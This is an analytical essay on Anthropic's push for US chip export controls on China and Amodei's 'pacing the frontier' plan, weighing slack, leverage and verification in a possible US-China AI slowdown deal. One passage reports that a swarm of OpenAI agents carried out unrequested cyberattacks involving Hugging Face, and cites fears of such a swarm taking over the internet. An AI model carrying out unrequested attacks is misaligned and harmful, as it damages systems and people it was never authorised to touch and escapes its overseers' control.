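Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* repeats the company's requests and presents them as a choice between two futures. In the first, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American lab releases a model with major new abilities, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world relies on American AI, and democracies set the rules.

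In the second scenario, the government leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers break into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI across the developing world from data centres that run on older chips, while companies inside China use American chips.

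The second scenario is closer to the present than Anthropic suggests. In its introduction, the company warns of China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario China is a few months behind, roughly where its best open models stood in late 2026. Anthropic also assumes that American policy decides the outcome. It offers no scenario in which China catches up despite strict controls, or in which China retaliates.

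Unlike in 2025, Anthropic now wanted the government to promote exports of American AI, and its list of requests no longer included caps on friendly countries. On exports, it had moved some way towards Glueck, who had argued for flooding the world market with American technology.

In Anthropic's first scenario, the US lead gives Washington "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The company does not say what Washington should offer, or whether it should ever relax the controls in return.

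### The bills and the November 2026 rule

Two bills that Amodei endorsed in June 2026 would meet some of the remaining requests. MATCH would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. OVERWATCH would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* that Anthropic backed several chip bills and left a major technology trade group in September because it was trying to soften them. Supporters of tighter controls hoped to attach new restrictions to the annual defence bill after the November midterm elections. OpenAI had called for strict controls in 2025 but had stopped pushing for them, and a lobbyist explained that nobody wanted to challenge the president.

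Anthropic's clearest success was the administration's new restrictions on AI chip exports. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the government announced them in the week of the visit, despite divisions among officials. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the rule stops Chinese AI developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres, as Chhabra and *2028* had both asked. It also requires licences for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of smuggling is high, which revives a small part of the Diffusion Rule.

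The H200 licences were still in place in early December. Rhodium Group estimates that cancelling them and properly enforcing the rules on smuggling and remote access would raise the American compute lead in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the lead would peak at sevenfold in 2027 and fall to between threefold and fivefold by 2030.

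Even with strict enforcement, the lead in 2030 could range from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending on how many chips China can make itself. Controls on chipmaking equipment will therefore probably matter more each year, but Anthropic was still waiting for much of what it had asked for on equipment.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies. Chinese companies sell cheaper models that compete with Claude, and fewer chips would make those models worse. The controls may also leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic and its rivals, because Nvidia could sell them the chips it cannot sell in China. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that a shortage of chips was holding back American labs.

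Chhabra replied that the company had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest". In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by businesses from China and other restricted countries. Anthropic gave up revenue, but it also made it harder for Chinese competitors to train on Claude's answers, so the decision does not clearly show whether national security or commercial interest motivated it.

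Anthropic's lobbying in 2026 is better evidence that it believes in the controls. OpenAI has much the same interest in weaker Chinese competitors, but it went quiet when the president's position became clear, while Anthropic kept asking for restrictions. Oracle, like Nvidia, earns money from sales that Anthropic wants to restrict. Nearly every company in this debate has a stake in the outcome, so independent estimates of what the controls achieve deserve more weight than any company's account of its motives.

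## Does the lead help or hinder an agreement with China?

Amodei now wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on slowing AI, while keeping the chip controls that China objects to. Whether these aims are compatible depends on how the United States would use its lead. A lead gives slack, which is how long the leader can slow down before a rival catches up. It may also give leverage, which is the ability to make the rival prefer an agreement by offering or withholding something. Amodei has explained the case for slack in some detail, but his case for leverage leaves out a step that others have tried to supply.

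### From scepticism to a three-step plan

In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that he was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation with China but thought the United States should try. He said one law could cover all American companies, but no authority could impose one on both countries, so by default they will race. He could imagine treaties making things 10% safer and thought that worth having. He thought more might be possible only with compelling evidence of a threat to every country, and he told people who wanted a pause to work first on producing that evidence.

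He still held this view in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He saw a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, but only if there was better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". Meanwhile, chip controls would give the democracies more time. The next month, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wanted democracies to be in the stronger position when countries negotiate the rules for powerful AI.

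In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause in its statement on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that builds their more capable successors. Amodei said "we should be willing to at least try" a pause, according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. But all the relevant developers would have to agree, including those in adversary countries, and the pause would have to be verifiable. He did not believe China would act responsibly during a pause. Anthropic has also argued against pausing alone, saying it "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

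Amodei went further in his own essay of that name, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps:

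1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

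The last step mainly concerns China, but in the same essay Amodei asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling, remote access and distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his estimate that these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, he restated the last step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

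Amodei had therefore changed his mind about the pace of AI but not about the controls. He does not appear to have offered to relax them in return for Chinese limits on AI. The closest he has come is his June 2026 proposal for a coalition whose members would share chips, but China would have to give up AI-powered repression to join.

### How much time a lead buys

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries are level, he said, the United States has no good options, because it has to worry both that China's AI is unsafe and that China will use it to dominate. In September he turned this into a rule, saying the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, according to Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026).

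A formula shows how this works. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate:

T = L / (s − r)

Suppose the leader is 6 months of full-speed progress ahead and slows to half speed, while the rival continues at full speed. The gap closes by half a month of progress every month, so the rival catches up after 12 months. If export controls cut the rival's speed to three-quarters of full speed, it catches up after 24 months.

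The leader gains less time for safety work than these figures suggest, because it keeps advancing. Running at half speed for 12 months delays its reaching a given level of capability by only 6 months, and doing so for 24 months delays it by 12. If the rival runs at full speed, the delay can't exceed the original lead, however the leader spreads out the slowdown. Without an agreement, a leader that wants more time has to start further ahead or slow the rival down. This is a good argument for chip controls even if China never agrees to anything.

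The American lead is probably too short to provide the extra time Amodei wants. He writes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. China's best open models are about three months behind the best American models on general ability. If China continued at full speed, the United States could therefore delay by only three months before China caught up. To gain a year by running at half speed without being overtaken, it would have to hold China to about 63% of full speed. Unreleased American models may make the true lead longer, but it would have to be several times longer to gain a year with China at full speed.

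Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI might develop, thinks even two years would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. He criticises Amodei for apparently assuming that a domestic slowdown would be enough.

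The formula may be too pessimistic, because it treats the two speeds as independent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. *America First* assumes that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could therefore pace alone. If Chinese companies stay close mainly by distilling American models, the lead could last much longer than the formula implies. But they would have less need to copy once their own AI could do much of the research.

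An agreement could provide far more time. If both countries slowed to half speed, the gap would never close, and the slowdown could last as long as both kept to it. But China would remain behind throughout, which is a reason for it to refuse.

### What leverage would require

A lead helps to bring about an agreement only if four things are true:

- The American advantage lasts until the two sides negotiate.
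- China wants what the United States is withholding enough to accept limits on its AI.
- The United States would really hand it over in return.
- Each side can verify that the other is keeping the agreement.

Amodei argues that the controls can make the American lead last. He treats verification as a requirement for an agreement, though he has not shown that China would meet it. He implies that China badly wants chips, since he expects it to fall behind without them. Others have had to propose what the United States would offer in return.

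Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have done this most directly. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), they answered Amodei's essay on DeepSeek by arguing that the rational American response was international collaboration. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), they argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it "permanently in second place". They propose that the United States use the threat of throttling China's AI progress to get an agreement that slows both countries, which their subtitle calls "Trade Throttling for Pacing".

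Such a deal would use the controls differently from Amodei's plan. If the purpose of the controls is slack, the United States should keep them whatever China does. To use them as leverage, it has to be willing to lift them, because China has no reason to make concessions if the controls will stay in place anyway. Lifting them also reduces slack. In the illustration, letting China return from 0.75 to full speed cuts the lead from 24 months to 12, unless China has agreed to slow down as well. The exchange is therefore safe for the United States only if it can verify that China keeps its side of the deal.

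### What Beijing has said

Two days after Amodei's September essay, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about it. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

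Rivals can compete and negotiate at once, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades. But Xiang has identified a gap in the proposal. Amodei asks China to slow down without saying what it would get in return, beyond a lower risk of catastrophe.

China's clearest official statement on computing power came a few days before the essay. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 9 September the commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "computing power monopoly". The ministry was responding to American accusations about distillation, though *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents very similar words as the ministry's reply to Amodei. The ministry also said that China was willing to discuss AI on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, and threatened countermeasures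 if the United States suppressed Chinese companies.

This suggests that Beijing would value relief from the controls. Chinese companies also want American chips enough to rent and smuggle them. But China's leaders may not accept limits on AI to get the chips, since they are also funding a domestic chip industry. The emphasis on equality fits Goldstein and Salib's view that China will refuse permanent second place, although governments often take firmer positions in public than in negotiations.

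Distrust of Anthropic specifically may make an agreement harder to reach. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who dislikes the race but says he has no choice but to join it. Liu writes that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is one researcher and does not set policy, but his reasons for continuing are close to those Amodei gives for the United States.

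Timing is also a problem. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. As it does, an offer of American chips becomes less valuable to China, which is a reason to negotiate early. Anthropic would rather wait because it expects talks to go better when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic could be right if a longer lead makes China more anxious for a deal. But Amodei also says AI will matter most geopolitically in the next three to five years, so waiting would use up much of the time when an agreement would be most useful.

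### Whether Washington would make the trade

The day after Amodei's essay was published, President Trump played down calls to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar belief among American policymakers and think tanks that the first country to reach something like AGI will gain a strategic advantage. Anyone who believes this has little reason to give up the lead in exchange for a treaty.

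Trump has been willing to trade chips, however. When he approved H200 sales, the US government got a share of the revenue but no limits on Chinese AI. The US can no longer offer China chips it can already buy as an incentive to slow down.

Amodei has a good reason for not offering chips. He told ChinaTalk that once a country has enough of them it can "make model after model", so the United States could not undo the sale if China broke the agreement. In the same interview, he was less worried about Chinese companies renting American chips, because the provider can cut off access instantly. Rented computing power would be safer to offer because the United States could withdraw it if China cheated, and the provider would know roughly how much each customer was using. China would still keep any model it had trained before losing access, and might not want to depend on its rival's data centres.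 But Amodei said in 2025 that large-scale renting would eventually have to stop, and by September 2026 he was asking Washington to crack down on it.

Lifland would first pause American AI research to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. A pause would be more convincing than speeches about cooperation. But by the formula, it would use up a three-month lead in three months if China continued at full speed, and arms-control talks usually take years.

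### Whether a large lead could provoke a war

A long lead might also make China act before any talks succeed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Bauschard writes that a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Even so, he does not want the United States to stop while China continues, and he thinks democracies need enough capability to deter an attack.

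The danger grows if Amodei's policy succeeds. A lead of a few months probably gives China little reason to take such a risk, but Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months that keeps growing. Chip controls also reduce what China would lose from a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an interruption in supply would hurt the United States more by comparison.

China has strong reasons not to attack. A war over Taiwan could devastate its economy and might lead to nuclear war, and its leaders would have to be confident both that AGI was near and that an attack would stop it. Amodei would add that two evenly matched countries are dangerous too, since neither can safely slow down. The risk of an attack is best seen as a reason to combine a lead with a believable offer of acceptable terms, which would give China less reason to act early.

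### Whether controls make verification harder

Denying China chips could make an agreement harder to verify. American export licences can record where American chips go, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hoped they would for a future pause, but they don't cover chips that Huawei makes for Chinese data centres. The United States can therefore learn less from its own records as China builds a separate supply chain. Smuggled chips are even harder to find, because their owners have reason to hide them.

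Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. They may work well inside American companies, but to use them in China, Beijing would have to let foreigners, or people foreigners trust, into its most valuable laboratories. That seems unlikely while the United States is openly trying to keep those laboratories behind.

But scarcity makes monitoring easier in one respect. If China has few advanced chips, it has fewer large data centres to monitor, and analysts can already estimate the computing power of some of them from satellite images. Controls therefore make it easier to estimate an upper limit on what China could be doing, but they may make it harder to get the inspections that would reveal its actual activities.

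### What the Trump–Xi meetings produced

Trump hosted the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026. Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing, agree on how to define urgent safety concerns, and share AI research. The White House announced steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded these steps in November.

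A hotline is useful whichever country is ahead, so agreement on one would be weak evidence about whether a lead gives the United States leverage. The same is true of a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. In a CBS interview after his September essay, Amodei said he thought this was the one treaty the two countries could probably sign. Neither the hotline nor the ban would slow AI development or require the United States to trade away chips.

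Around Trump's visit to China in November, Washington restricted the rental of American chips abroad but left the H200 licences in place. It does not appear to have offered to change either policy as part of a deal on the pace of AI, and until it does, nobody will know whether China would accept.
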